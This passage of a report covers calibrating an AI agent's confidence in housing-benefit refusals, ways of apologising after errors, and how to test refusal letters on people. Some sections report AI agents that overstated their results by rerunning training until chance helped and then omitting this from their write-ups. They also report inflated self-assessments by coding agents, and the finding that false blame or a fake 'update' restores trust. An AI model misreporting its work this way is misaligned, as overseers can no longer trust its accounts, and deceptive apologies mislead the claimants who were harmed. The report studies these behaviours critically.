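But the agency can't tell from the trial how many good borrowers there were. If there were 600 in each set, the advised officers were wrong in 150 of their 500 refusals, or 30%. If there were 700, they were wrong in half. The agency would therefore know that the advice helps, but not what level of confidence to print on a refusal.

The most direct remedy is to approve a random sample of the applicants the system would refuse and see how many repay. If the agency lends to 100 of them and 40 repay, about 40% of such refusals are wrong. The other 60 loans leave the agency with losses and the borrowers with debts they can't repay, so the loans should be small. Few people would accept the same test in bail decisions, where it would mean releasing defendants at random.

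Differences between decision-makers can partly replace random approvals. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that one official might approve an applicant whom another would refuse. If applications reach officials more or less at random, the results of the lenient officials' extra approvals give some evidence of how the applicants refused by strict officials would have fared, but not of how applicants whom every official would refuse would have fared.

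Analysts who test only on approved applicants can misjudge a system's fairness as well as its accuracy. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing this for credit algorithms. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers using another model's predictions to fill in the missing outcomes for refused applicants. This lets analysts include those applicants in the calculation, but the predictions are likely to be least accurate for them because nobody has seen their outcomes.

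Fraud investigators face a similar gap, because insurers usually investigate only the claims with the highest predicted risk. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) reports simulations in which this strategy could keep a model from ever learning the true pattern of fraud. Drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted risk, appeared to solve the problem. Investigators would then be eight times as likely to check a claim with a 40% predicted risk as one with a 5% risk, but they would still check some of the 5% claims. An agency that estimates error rates from such a sample has to weight each claim to reflect its chance of selection, counting a claim with a 1-in-50 chance as 50 claims.

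Random checks are feasible on a large scale. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts* (2026), sampling for fraud and error covered 91% of UK benefit spending in 2025–26. Checking payments cannot identify people who should have been paid but got nothing, so an agency that wants to calibrate its stated confidence in refusals has to sample refusals.

### Three ways to correct the figures

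If a system always states 95% confidence but is right 78% of the time, the operator can replace 95% with 78%. If it states many levels of confidence, the operator needs a rule for converting them. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and conformal prediction all derive this rule from audited cases that were not used to build the system.

Temperature scaling adjusts every confidence figure with one number, the temperature *T*. The developer converts each figure into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by *T* and converts the result back. They try different values of *T* on the audited cases and keep the one that makes the actual results most likely. For the 200 refusals, the log-odds of 95% and 78% are 2.94 and 1.27, so *T* is 2.94 / 1.27, or about 2.3. With this temperature, 99% becomes 88% and 80% becomes 64%.

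Temperature scaling keeps the cases in the same order, so discrimination neither improves nor worsens. It does not guarantee calibration, because one temperature may not fit every confidence level. In the three-level example above, the system was overconfident at 95% and underconfident at 55%. A temperature of 2.3 would correct the 95% figure but lower the 55% figure to 52%, further from the true 60%.

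Isotonic regression lets each level move separately, provided that higher stated confidence never leads to a lower corrected figure. The developer lists the levels in order with the share of right decisions at each. Wherever the share falls as confidence rises, they merge the neighbouring levels and use the combined share, and they repeat this until no falls remain. With 50 audited cases at each level, it might work out like this:

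| Stated confidence | Share right in the audit | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 54% |
| 70% | 72% | 69% |
| 80% | 66% | 69% |
| 90% | 86% | 86% |

The corrected figures are guaranteed to match the audited cases on average within each merged level. They are more likely to match new cases if the agency audited a large number. With only a few dozen per level, chance variation in the audited cases carries over into the figures in the letters, so temperature scaling is often safer.

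Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a corrected percentage. The agency chooses how often the set should contain the right answer, say 90%. It takes 200 audited claims, approvals as well as refusals, and scores each one as 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer. The 181st smallest score (201 × 0.9, rounded up) becomes the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.70, the set for a new claim includes every answer to which the system gives a probability of at least 30%. If the system gives 95% to "not eligible" and 5% to "eligible", the set contains only "not eligible". If it gives them 60% and 40%, the set contains both, and the agency passes the claim to a caseworker.

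This method has the strongest guarantee. As long as new claims come from the same mix as the audited ones, the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the system's probabilities are. Poor probabilities mean that more claims keep both answers. But the average covers all claims, so the rate can be much lower for some groups. If the sets contain the right answer for 97.5% of claims with printed agreements and only 60% of those with handwritten ones, and a fifth of agreements are handwritten, the average is still 90%. The agency can guard against this by calculating a separate cut-off for each group.

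All three methods rely on future cases resembling the audited ones. None would have fixed the DWP's tool if the claims in regular use differed from those in the pilot.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

With an agent built on a language model, the operator also has to decide which figure to calibrate. There are four main options:

| Option | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
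| Token probabilities | The operator reads the probability that the model gave to each token, or piece of text, in its answer | Many commercial providers do not release them |
| Agreement across samples | The operator runs the same case several times and counts how often the answers match | It multiplies the cost, and a repeated error looks certain |
| Stated percentage | The operator asks the model how confident it is | The figures tend to be too high |
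| Training | The developer rewards the model for accurate confidence | It requires control of the model and many cases with known outcomes |

The best measure of confidence seems to depend on the model and the task. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), state near-maximum confidence for more than 90% of their answers, right or wrong, and that token probabilities distinguish right answers from wrong ones much better.

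Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found the opposite for models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters. The models researched hard questions, mostly by searching the web. For two of the models, they compared stated percentages, token probabilities and agreement across eight attempts on three sets of questions. At the end of the task, the stated percentage had an average AUC of about 0.84, compared with about 0.82 for the best measure of agreement and about 0.75 for the best measure of token probability. Agreement did better than the stated percentage on one set, but it took eight times as much computation.

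Confidence figures with a high AUC rank cases well but can still be inaccurate. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In one test, they predicted how long a person of a given age and sex would live. Their stated confidence that a prediction was within a year of the truth averaged 34%, but the real chance was under 10%.

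People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. An operator therefore can't apply one correction to every case. If the housing agency lowers all the agent's confidence figures because they are too high for blurred scans, the figures for clear scans may become less accurate.

In the lifespan test, models that work through a problem before answering were better calibrated than ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them more recent, on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about level with the one person who took the test (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model released around the same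 time as the best ones, had the worst, at 0.367. Newer models have since come out, and an operator cannot assume they are better calibrated.

Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. This is a harsh comparison, because a model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, even though it is perfectly calibrated and twice as accurate as guessing. But no perfectly calibrated system can score worse than 0.25, and Flash-Lite did, so its stated confidence was certainly wrong.

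A language model's stated confidence may be unreliable partly because it has little to do with what the model has computed about its own accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models, but stated confidence depended on a separate, almost unrelated signal. Adjusting the models' internal activity so that stated confidence followed the accuracy signal greatly reduced calibration error. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, that a language model learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they do. Under either explanation, an operator should check how often a model is right when it states "95%" before relying on that figure.

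Training can narrow the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A developer can have the model state its confidence and give it a higher reward for a lower Brier score, so that its average reward is highest when it states its true chance of being right. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, can only reinforce figures that the model produces. A model that almost always answers "95%" rarely produces a 60% that could be rewarded. The paper's remedy is to first train the model on examples with a wider spread of figures.

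### Tasks with many steps

The housing agent might work in five steps: reading the scan, extracting the date, finding the rule, comparing the date with the rule and drafting the letter. If each step is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and any error makes the decision wrong, the decision is right only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. An agent that reports its confidence in the last step could therefore state 95% for refusals that are right about as often as the agency's. In practice errors are not independent, and agents sometimes catch their own mistakes, so nobody can calculate the true figure from the accuracy of each step alone.

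Auditing such tasks also takes a lot of work. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) points out that each labelled example requires a complete run of the agent and a human evaluation of the result, and that failures are harder to trace when there are many steps.

Coding agents show how wide the gap can be. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks, then had another copy of each model review the finished work and estimate its chance of being correct:

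| Model | Estimated success | Actual success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs, rather than judge whether the work was correct, lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the change simply lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Platt scaling, which works like temperature scaling but can also shift every estimate up or down, brought that model's ECE to 0.01. Rescaling does not change the order of the estimates, so the AUC would still have been 0.58, and the corrected estimates would be well calibrated but nearly useless for finding the failures.

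Final confidence was far more informative in the web research that Li and colleagues studied than in code review. This may be because an agent that finds a page confirming its answer has better evidence than a reviewer looking at plausible code. An operator's own task will probably differ from both, so the operator needs to test how informative confidence is on that task.

Neither experiment supports relying on confidence measured partway through a task. Halfway through the web research, no measure had an average AUC above 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to agents changing direction. In one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one such change, so an early confidence figure often described a line of search the agent later dropped. In the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 usually became less confident as they worked, but by about the same amount whether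 they went on to succeed or fail. If the housing agency uses confidence to choose which files a caseworker sees, it should normally take the final figure.

Developers may be able to improve the earlier figures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained an agent by scoring its confidence at each step against the final outcome. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. The trained agent could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A housing agent like this could warn that handwritten agreements are risky, but might not detect that it had misread this one.

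An agent's account of its own work cannot replace an audit. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Owen and Bye reported an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which AI agents tried to invent a new method for training models. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

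Epoch AI's researchers found this out by checking the results and reading the agents' records. An auditor at the housing agency should likewise check a case note that reads "tenancy date verified" against the tenancy agreement.

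## Responding after a mistake

Once an appeal or an audit shows that the £2,000 refusal was wrong, the agency has to decide what to do and what to tell the claimant. Experiments suggest that an apology alone achieves little and that an explanation often helps. But the explanations that restore the most trust are not always true. Most of the research has also involved people who lost nothing.

### What a response can contain

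A response can have up to five parts, each aimed at a different reaction:

| Part | Example | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | "We were wrong to refuse your claim." | The suspicion that the agency hides its errors |
| Regret | "We are sorry that you went without this money." | Resentment |
| Cause | "Our software read 'Mar' as 'May'." | The expectation that it will happen again |
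| Remedy | "We have paid you £2,000." | The loss itself |
| Revised confidence | "Refusals like yours are right 78% of the time, not 95%." | How far people rely on the next decision |

*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises the philosopher Nick Smith's list of 12 features of a full apology, which include setting out the facts, accepting responsibility, having the standing to accept it and committing to reform. A recorded apology to callers on hold has almost none of these features. After serious harm, such a scripted apology may even be insulting.

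Software has trouble meeting this standard, however well it writes. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue that chatbots are not the kind of moral agents that can apologise. The housing agency can accept responsibility, pay the claimant and change its procedures, so the apology should come from the agency rather than its software.

People can respond when a machine expresses regret. In *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2022), participants played a military-style game with a robotic teammate that failed to detect an approaching enemy. The robot then offered an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Expressing regret was crucial for restoring trust, and combining it with an explanation worked best. This makes it tempting for operators to add expressions of regret, since each takes only a line of text.

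### Why the most effective apology may be untrue

Blaming something outside the system can restore more reliance than admitting a limitation. The evidence comes from two experiments in a 2026 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which the consultancy OwnYourAI summarises in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. Participants took advice from either an AI system or a human expert. One task, estimating a person's weight, had a right answer. The other, scoring attractiveness, was a matter of opinion. The adviser gave accurate estimates, made an obvious error and then responded in one of four ways:

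- It gave no apology.
- It apologised without giving a reason.
- It apologised and admitted a limitation, such as that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image.
- It apologised and blamed an outside cause, such as that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images.

When the AI apologised without giving a reason, the apology did not significantly restore either reliance on its advice or confidence in it. When both advisers erred and apologised, the weight participants gave to the advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. On the weight-guessing task, blaming an outside cause restored more reliance on the AI than admitting a limitation did. It also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. On the attractiveness task, giving a reason made no significant difference.

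OwnYourAI's summary suggests that people assume an AI's competence is fixed. If so, they would expect an AI that admits a limitation to make the same error again, whereas someone can always supply better data if the AI blames its data. But the two explanations could easily describe the same fault, since a system that wasn't trained on similar images will probably handle them badly. People may have been responding more to the wording than to any real difference in the cause.

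If blaming outside causes restores the most reliance, an operator that chooses its explanations for that purpose will blame outside causes whether or not they were at fault. For example, a housing agency might tell a claimant that her scanned agreement was unclear. If the date was legible, that explanation would be false and would shift the blame from the agency to her. The agency could instead say that its software agent had never been trained on agreements like hers. That might be true, but the gap could still be the fault of the developer, which chose the training data, or of the agency, which chose to use the agent.

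According to the summary, the researchers accept that such apologies can be deceitful, but suggest that deceit might be permissible where kindness matters more than strict honesty, for example to keep someone calm while a navigation aid guides them through danger. A claimant reading a letter two months later faces no such emergency, and she needs to know the real cause to judge whether her next claim will fail in the same way.

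Honesty may not lose the agency much trust anyway. *AI Apology*, a 2024 research review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, found that most studies favour taking responsibility over blaming outside causes, and that denial does worst. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small study of 37 people, participants thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted the blame and apologised sincerely. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played an investment game with an AI adviser. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, that study found that accepting blame worked better for a human-like agent, while blaming outside causes worked better for a machine-like one. An apology from an agency's staff is probably closer to one from the human-like agent, although none of these experiments tested staff apologies.

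### Explanations, sympathy and a plain "I'm sorry"

Ashktorab and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 162 people read conversations between a fictional user, Alice, and a chatbot that made three kinds of mistake. For each mistake, participants chose between two apologies at a time. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry", an explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one acknowledged its effect on Alice. Every apology came with the same successful correction.

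| Mistake | What the chatbot did | Which apology people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Got the time of a booking wrong | Explanatory, then empathic, then rote |
| Bias | Suggested nursing or teaching to a woman who liked problem solving | Empathic; the other two did not differ significantly |
| Hallucination | Invented a research paper | No significant preference |

About half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. Among those who rejected one, 12% called it an excuse or an attempt to shift the blame. This was a particular problem after the biased suggestion, where the chatbot attributed its assumption to stereotypes in its training data. That explanation may have been accurate, but some people took it as a justification.

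The misread tenancy date is a factual error, so these results support giving an explanation. If the agent had refused the claim because of the claimant's nationality, the agency would need to acknowledge the wrong before explaining its cause. In either case, the explanation should make clear that the agency accepts responsibility.

The experiment measured which apology people preferred and had no version without an apology, so it cannot show whether any of the apologies made people more forgiving. Alice also got a correct answer immediately and thanked the chatbot, so her experience was very different from going two months without £2,000.

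Trust ratings may understate how much explanations affect behaviour. TU Dortmund describes an experiment in which 261 people interacted with a conversational AI agent that failed and then tried to regain their trust. Human-like responses and explanations of the system restored trust ratings about equally, but significantly more people continued using the system after an explanation.

### How quickly trust recovers

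Trust usually returns more slowly than good performance, as the betting game also suggested. At the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Martell, Baweja and Dreslin (2025) tested three ways to restore trust in *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations*. They showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Each participant received confidence scores, an explanation of the system's capabilities, or the ability to give feedback and exercise some control. After each answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

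Trust fell immediately after the error and recovered far more slowly than ratings of reliability. Its recovery followed a logarithmic curve, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. If trust gained five points between the first and second correct answers, it would gain another five by the fourth and five more by the eighth.

Confidence scores did as well as the other two remedies, but no better. Because every participant received a remedy, all three may have been ineffective. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate difference between them, since each remedy was tested on only about 23 people, if the groups were equal.

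Some of the delay was reasonable, because participants could judge each answer on its own merits, but their trust in the model had to reflect its whole record. The model's cumulative accuracy was 67% after its error on the third question, 90% after ten questions and 95% after all 20. Some participants said they still distrusted the model despite its later accuracy. That distrust is harder to justify on trivia, but it might be sensible where one error costs £2,000.

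How quickly confidence recovers also depends on whether people expect the error to recur. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures*, gave 286 people identical forecasts of students' grades, described as coming from either an "algorithmic" system that followed fixed rules or an "AI" system that learned. After five nearly perfect forecasts, the sixth was off by more than 20%. Average confidence after that error was 57% in the algorithm and 67% in the AI. Over the next six rounds, confidence rose by about 1.6 percentage points a round for the algorithm and 2.4 for the AI.

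Participants thought the algorithm was more likely than the AI to repeat its error, and this belief statistically explained its lower satisfaction ratings. In a later study, explaining why the error had occurred removed the difference between the two systems. An agency can therefore help trust recover by fixing the cause of an error and telling people what it changed, even if it doesn't call its software "AI".

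The timing of an error matters partly because it determines how long people have to regain trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) had 364 people watch an AI system classify 14 images as either security threats or content harmful to children. In most versions, the system made one false alarm. Average trust at the end was 3.03 out of 5 after severe errors and 3.27 after minor ones. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last.

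That result came mainly from the military task. On the social media task, no differences between individual conditions were statistically significant, and some participants described regaining confidence after an early error. However, Freel and colleagues measured trust only once, after the last image. People who saw an early error then saw up to 13 correct classifications, over which their trust could recover, while those who saw a late error saw none afterwards. A claimant who receives a single letter is like the people who saw a late error, because she has seen one severe error and nothing since.

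Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by ending each session with accurate or confident answers. An agency could similarly time its satisfaction survey to follow a successful payment.

### When people cannot check the answer

A claimant can check her tenancy date but perhaps not the agency's income calculation. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) studied this kind of situation in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They asked 300 people to judge a simulated AI system's identifications of either shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, while others were obscure or invented. Participants received no feedback and were right about the unfamiliar ones only about half the time.

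Participants used the system's familiar identifications, which they could check, to judge its unfamiliar ones. The odds that they would accept an unfamiliar identification were about 1.6 times as high if the system had just got a familiar one right. As in the betting game, distrust spread from one kind of question to another. This is sensible only if the system's accuracy on the two kinds is related.

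The AI was right 80% of the time in the first stage, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third stage, most participants saw one of four messages. The differences that Pareek and colleagues report imply the following effects on final trust, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Message | Shapes, compared with no message | Animals, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's model has been updated | +0.71 | +0.72 |
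| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise to do better | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial of fault | −0.24 | −0.34 |

Only the update message clearly beat saying nothing. The apology did significantly better than denial, but its advantage over no message could have been due to chance. Each group had just 30 people per task.

The update message even raised trust above its level before the errors, although the AI was no more accurate than in the first stage. The researchers had scripted every answer, so there was no model to update, and they added a six-second delay to make the update seem more real. One participant wrote, "I trusted it almost completely again after it informed me of technical improvements."

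An operator could announce an update without changing anything, and people who cannot check the answers would be unlikely to find out. The agency should therefore announce an update only after testing the new version on fresh cases, including the kind the old version got wrong. It should also give the result, such as "The old version misread 22 of 100 scanned dates, and the new one misread 4."

### A hedge before the mistake or an apology after it

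*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) reports an experiment in which civilians and military personnel worked with an autonomous agent that gave them bad advice. The experiment varied whether the agent communicated its uncertainty and whether it apologised afterwards. Among civilians, trust fell less when the agent had communicated its uncertainty, and recovered more when it apologised. Neither effect appeared among the military participants.

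The hedge reduced the fall in trust, and the apology helped trust recover. These are separate effects, so they don't show whether the hedge or the apology does more for trust overall. The participants were also the agent's teammates, not people it had refused something, and the study measured trust but did not measure forgiveness.

A stronger reason to state doubt early is that it can reach claimants while they still have time to appeal. If 220 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, an accurate statement of doubt can reach all 220 people, whereas an apology reaches only those whose refusals someone has already found to be wrong. The agency should give both, because a warning does not excuse it from apologising.

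### Return, forgiveness and redress

Most of these experiments measured trust or reliance, but a claimant who has nowhere else to apply may return without forgiving the agency. Redress, which is separate from both return and forgiveness, means correcting the decision and making good the loss. The agency owes it whether or not she forgives anyone. Suppose she spent £120 on her appeal and her landlord charged her £60 for late rent. If the agency pays only the £2,000, she is still £180 worse off. The UK's Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public bodies, advises them to put people, where possible, in the position they would otherwise have been in.

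Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which an acknowledgement with an explanation did more for trust and willingness to return than compensation alone, though compensation may have produced more immediate satisfaction. A claimant's right to the money does not depend on whether paying it helps the agency's reputation, so a good explanation does not justify paying less.

Lawyers may advise against apologising in case it counts as an admission. In England and Wales, under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology or offer of redress does not by itself amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty. A detailed account of the cause could still be evidence in court, so the agency may want legal advice on the wording, but this risk does not justify giving a false cause.

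### Answering the housing claimant

The agency should respond in this order:

1. Correct the decision. It should reverse the refusal and pay the £2,000 without asking her to apply again. It should also correct the tenancy date in every system that copied it, or the same error may cause another refusal.
2. Compensate her. It should ask what the delay cost her and refund the £180. Payment should not depend on her accepting the apology or dropping a complaint.
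3. Explain truthfully. "A computer error" would be accurate but incomplete if a caseworker approved the refusal without opening the file and the template always printed "95% certain".
4. Name who answers for it. This should be a manager with authority over the service. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* warns that people may continue to hold the human they deal with responsible even when a system shares the work, so the caseworker should not be the only person named.
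5. Find the others. The agency should recheck every refusal that relied on a scanned date, without waiting for appeals. If there are 1,000 and 22% are wrong, it owes money to about 220 more people. At £15 a file, the search would cost £15,000, or about £68 for each person it finds if it catches every error.

The letter could read:

> We were wrong to refuse your claim. Your tenancy began on 2 March, so you qualified. Today we paid you £2,000, plus £180 for your appeal costs and your landlord's late fee. If the delay cost you anything else, you can tell us. Our software read "Mar" as "May" on your tenancy agreement, and a caseworker approved the refusal without checking the date. We told you in our letter that the decision was 95% certain to be correct, but we had never checked that figure. When we did, we found that only 78% of refusals like yours were right. We are sorry. You went two months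 without money that we owed you, and we gave you a false reason not to challenge us. I run this service and am responsible for putting this right. We have stopped refusing claims because of a scanned date unless a caseworker has read the document. We are also rechecking past refusals and will pay anyone else we wrongly turned down. My direct number is below. If you are unhappy with this response, you can complain to the ombudsman for free.

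The agency should send this letter only if every statement in it is true, including the one about what it has stopped doing.

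## Testing the message on people

An audit can show that 78% is the right figure, but the agency has to try the letter on people to find out how they react. The test has to separate the effect of the stated confidence from the effect of the mistake. It also needs real stakes and many participants.

### Four groups with something to lose

To find out whether stated confidence changes blame, forgiveness and trust, researchers have to vary both the confidence and the outcome:

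| | The refusal is wrong | The refusal is right |
|---|---|---|
| "95% certain" | Confident mistake | Confident correct refusal |
| "60% certain" | Hesitant mistake | Hesitant correct refusal |

People in the two mistake groups suffer the same error and loss, so any difference between the groups must come from the expressed confidence or from chance. The betting game had no group with a hesitant mistake, so this comparison was not possible there.

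The study includes groups with correct refusals because a confident refusal may annoy people even when it is right. Suppose participants rate the agency's fault from 1 to 7, and the averages are 5.5 for confident mistakes, 5.0 for hesitant mistakes, 3.4 for confident correct refusals and 3.2 for hesitant correct refusals. Confidence then adds 0.5 points of blame after a mistake and 0.2 after a correct refusal, so only 0.3 points are specific to mistakes.

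The participants should be people who have recently applied for housing support or something similar, and they need a stake in the result, as in the loan game that Gemalmaz and Yin used. They could apply for a £10 bonus, with an appeal that costs 60p and corrects a wrong refusal 60% of the time. An appeal would then pay on average if the refusal was less than 90% certain to be right, exactly as with the £2,000 claim. The test could run like this:

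1. Each participant applies for the bonus, using documents that the researchers supply. A simulated agent refuses, and its letter gives one of the two percentages.
2. The participant decides whether to pay for an appeal.
3. Everyone learns whether the refusal was right. This happens before anyone decides the appeals, because people who had already won their money back would probably be calmer.
4. Participants rate their anger, their trust in the agent and the agency, and how far the agent, the caseworker and the agency are each at fault.
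5. The researchers apologise to everyone whom the agent wrongly refused, and pay them. A week later, all participants repeat the ratings and choose whether the agent or a person will decide a second application.

The repeated ratings and the final choice measure forgiveness. Unlike real claimants, participants have an alternative to the agent.

The researchers have to script the mistakes, because if the "95%" were accurate, they would need 15,700 refusals at that level to get 785 confident mistakes. This is awkward because economists usually avoid deceiving participants, a practice Irlenbusch lists among the standards of the field. The researchers could say at the start that the percentage describes the agent's record on ordinary cases and that they chose the cases for the study. That would be honest, but some participants might then ignore the percentage, and the test would understate its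 effect.

### Whether the right people appeal

In this design, the percentage is unrelated to whether the refusal is right, so it cannot help anyone recognise a wrong one. To choose between letters, the agency needs a second test that compares the current letter with a new one, again on both wrong and correct refusals. Suppose it tries three letters, and the results would look like this for 1,000 real refusals:

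| Letter | Appeals against the 220 wrong refusals | Appeals against the 780 correct refusals | Claimants' total gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident ("95% certain") | 22 (10%) | 78 (10%) | £14,400 |
| Cautious ("may not be correct") | 66 (30%) | 234 (30%) | £43,200 |
| Specific (gives the date the agent read) | 88 (40%) | 117 (15%) | £81,000 |

The cautious letter leaves claimants better off than the overconfident one because, when 22% of refusals are wrong, an appeal is worth making on average. But it raises appeals by 20 percentage points whether the refusal is right or wrong, so it only makes people more willing to appeal in general. The specific letter raises appeals by 30 points when the refusal is wrong and by 5 when it is right. It leads to fewer appeals than the cautious letter but more corrected mistakes.

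There is a theoretical reason to expect this from a letter that gives the facts. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proves that people have grounds to contest a decision if a fact fed into the model was wrong and the correct fact would reverse the result. The proof assumes that the model decides correctly when its facts are correct, so it is less useful to a claimant whose date was right but whose agent misapplied the rule. The paper also argues that people should be able to try other inputs. The agency could allow this with a web page where the claimant enters "2 March" and sees whether she would qualify.

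### How many people the test needs

Power is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, they need about this many people in each:

2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² / *d*²

The 1.960 comes from the 5% level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. For a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, the result is 2 × 7.85 / 0.04, or about 393. *A Power Primer* (Cohen, 1992) gives the same number and classes an effect of this size as small. If blame ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that effect is a difference of 0.3 points.

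That is enough to compare confident mistakes with hesitant ones. It takes more people to show that confidence matters more after a mistake than after a correct refusal. Statisticians call this an interaction, and here it is a difference between two differences:

(confident mistake − hesitant mistake) − (confident correct − hesitant correct)

Four averages now contribute chance variation instead of two, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. That gives 4 × 7.85 / 0.04 = 785 people in each of the four groups.

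| Effect to detect | People per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of 0.2 between two groups | 393 | 786 |
| Interaction of 0.2 | 785 | 3,140 |
| Interaction of 0.14 | about 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| Interaction of 0.1 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

An interaction of 0.2 means that confidence has an effect of 0.2 after a mistake and none after a correct refusal. If confidence still has some effect after a correct refusal, but a smaller one, the interaction is smaller. According to Data Colada, a blog about research methods, detecting a 70% reduction takes four times as many people per group as the original two-group comparison, roughly the case in the third row. The last row matches *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so if it is also half the size,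 researchers need 16 (4²) times as many people.

Many studies have too few participants to reliably detect an interaction. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that their median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. If a study with so little power finds no interaction, that is very weak evidence that none exists. The opposite error is also common. Researchers may find that confidence has a significant effect after mistakes but not after correct refusals, and conclude that the two effects differ without testing the difference.

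The same paper found that statistical power rose by 75% when each participant took part in more than one condition. This design would suit a comparison of letters, but it is riskier for measuring blame, because someone who has just seen one confident mistake may react differently to the next.

For appeals, which are yes-or-no choices, Cohen's tables show that 392 people per group are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 29%, or from 5% to 10%. The agency should not count on a larger effect, because DellaVigna and Linos found that most people who forecast the results of government trials of "nudges", such as reworded letters, overestimated the impact. If the agency is especially worried about missing a harmful effect, it could aim for 90% power. That takes 525 people per group for a difference of 0.2, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes for testing differences in an unpaired t-test*.

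### Why existing studies are weak guides

Some published experiments have parts of this design. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared high and low AI certainty, and right and wrong advice. The AI's certainty affected participants' confidence in their own decisions more than the correctness of its advice did. But the participants were users of the AI, not people affected by the decisions.

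Imagined scenarios are the most common shortcut, and researchers disagree about how far to trust them. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (2024), Forster and Neugebauer sent 3,002 applications to German employers and recorded the replies. Eight weeks later, they showed the same employers nearly identical applicants in a survey. The survey answers did not match the real replies well, even after the researchers excluded people who had made little effort or given socially desirable answers. In *Invalidating Factorial Survey Experiments Using Invalid Comparisons Is Bad Practice* (2025), Pickett argued that the comparison was invalid. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto got better results from a survey in which people compared two immigrants side by side. Its estimates were within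 2 percentage points of the real effects on average.

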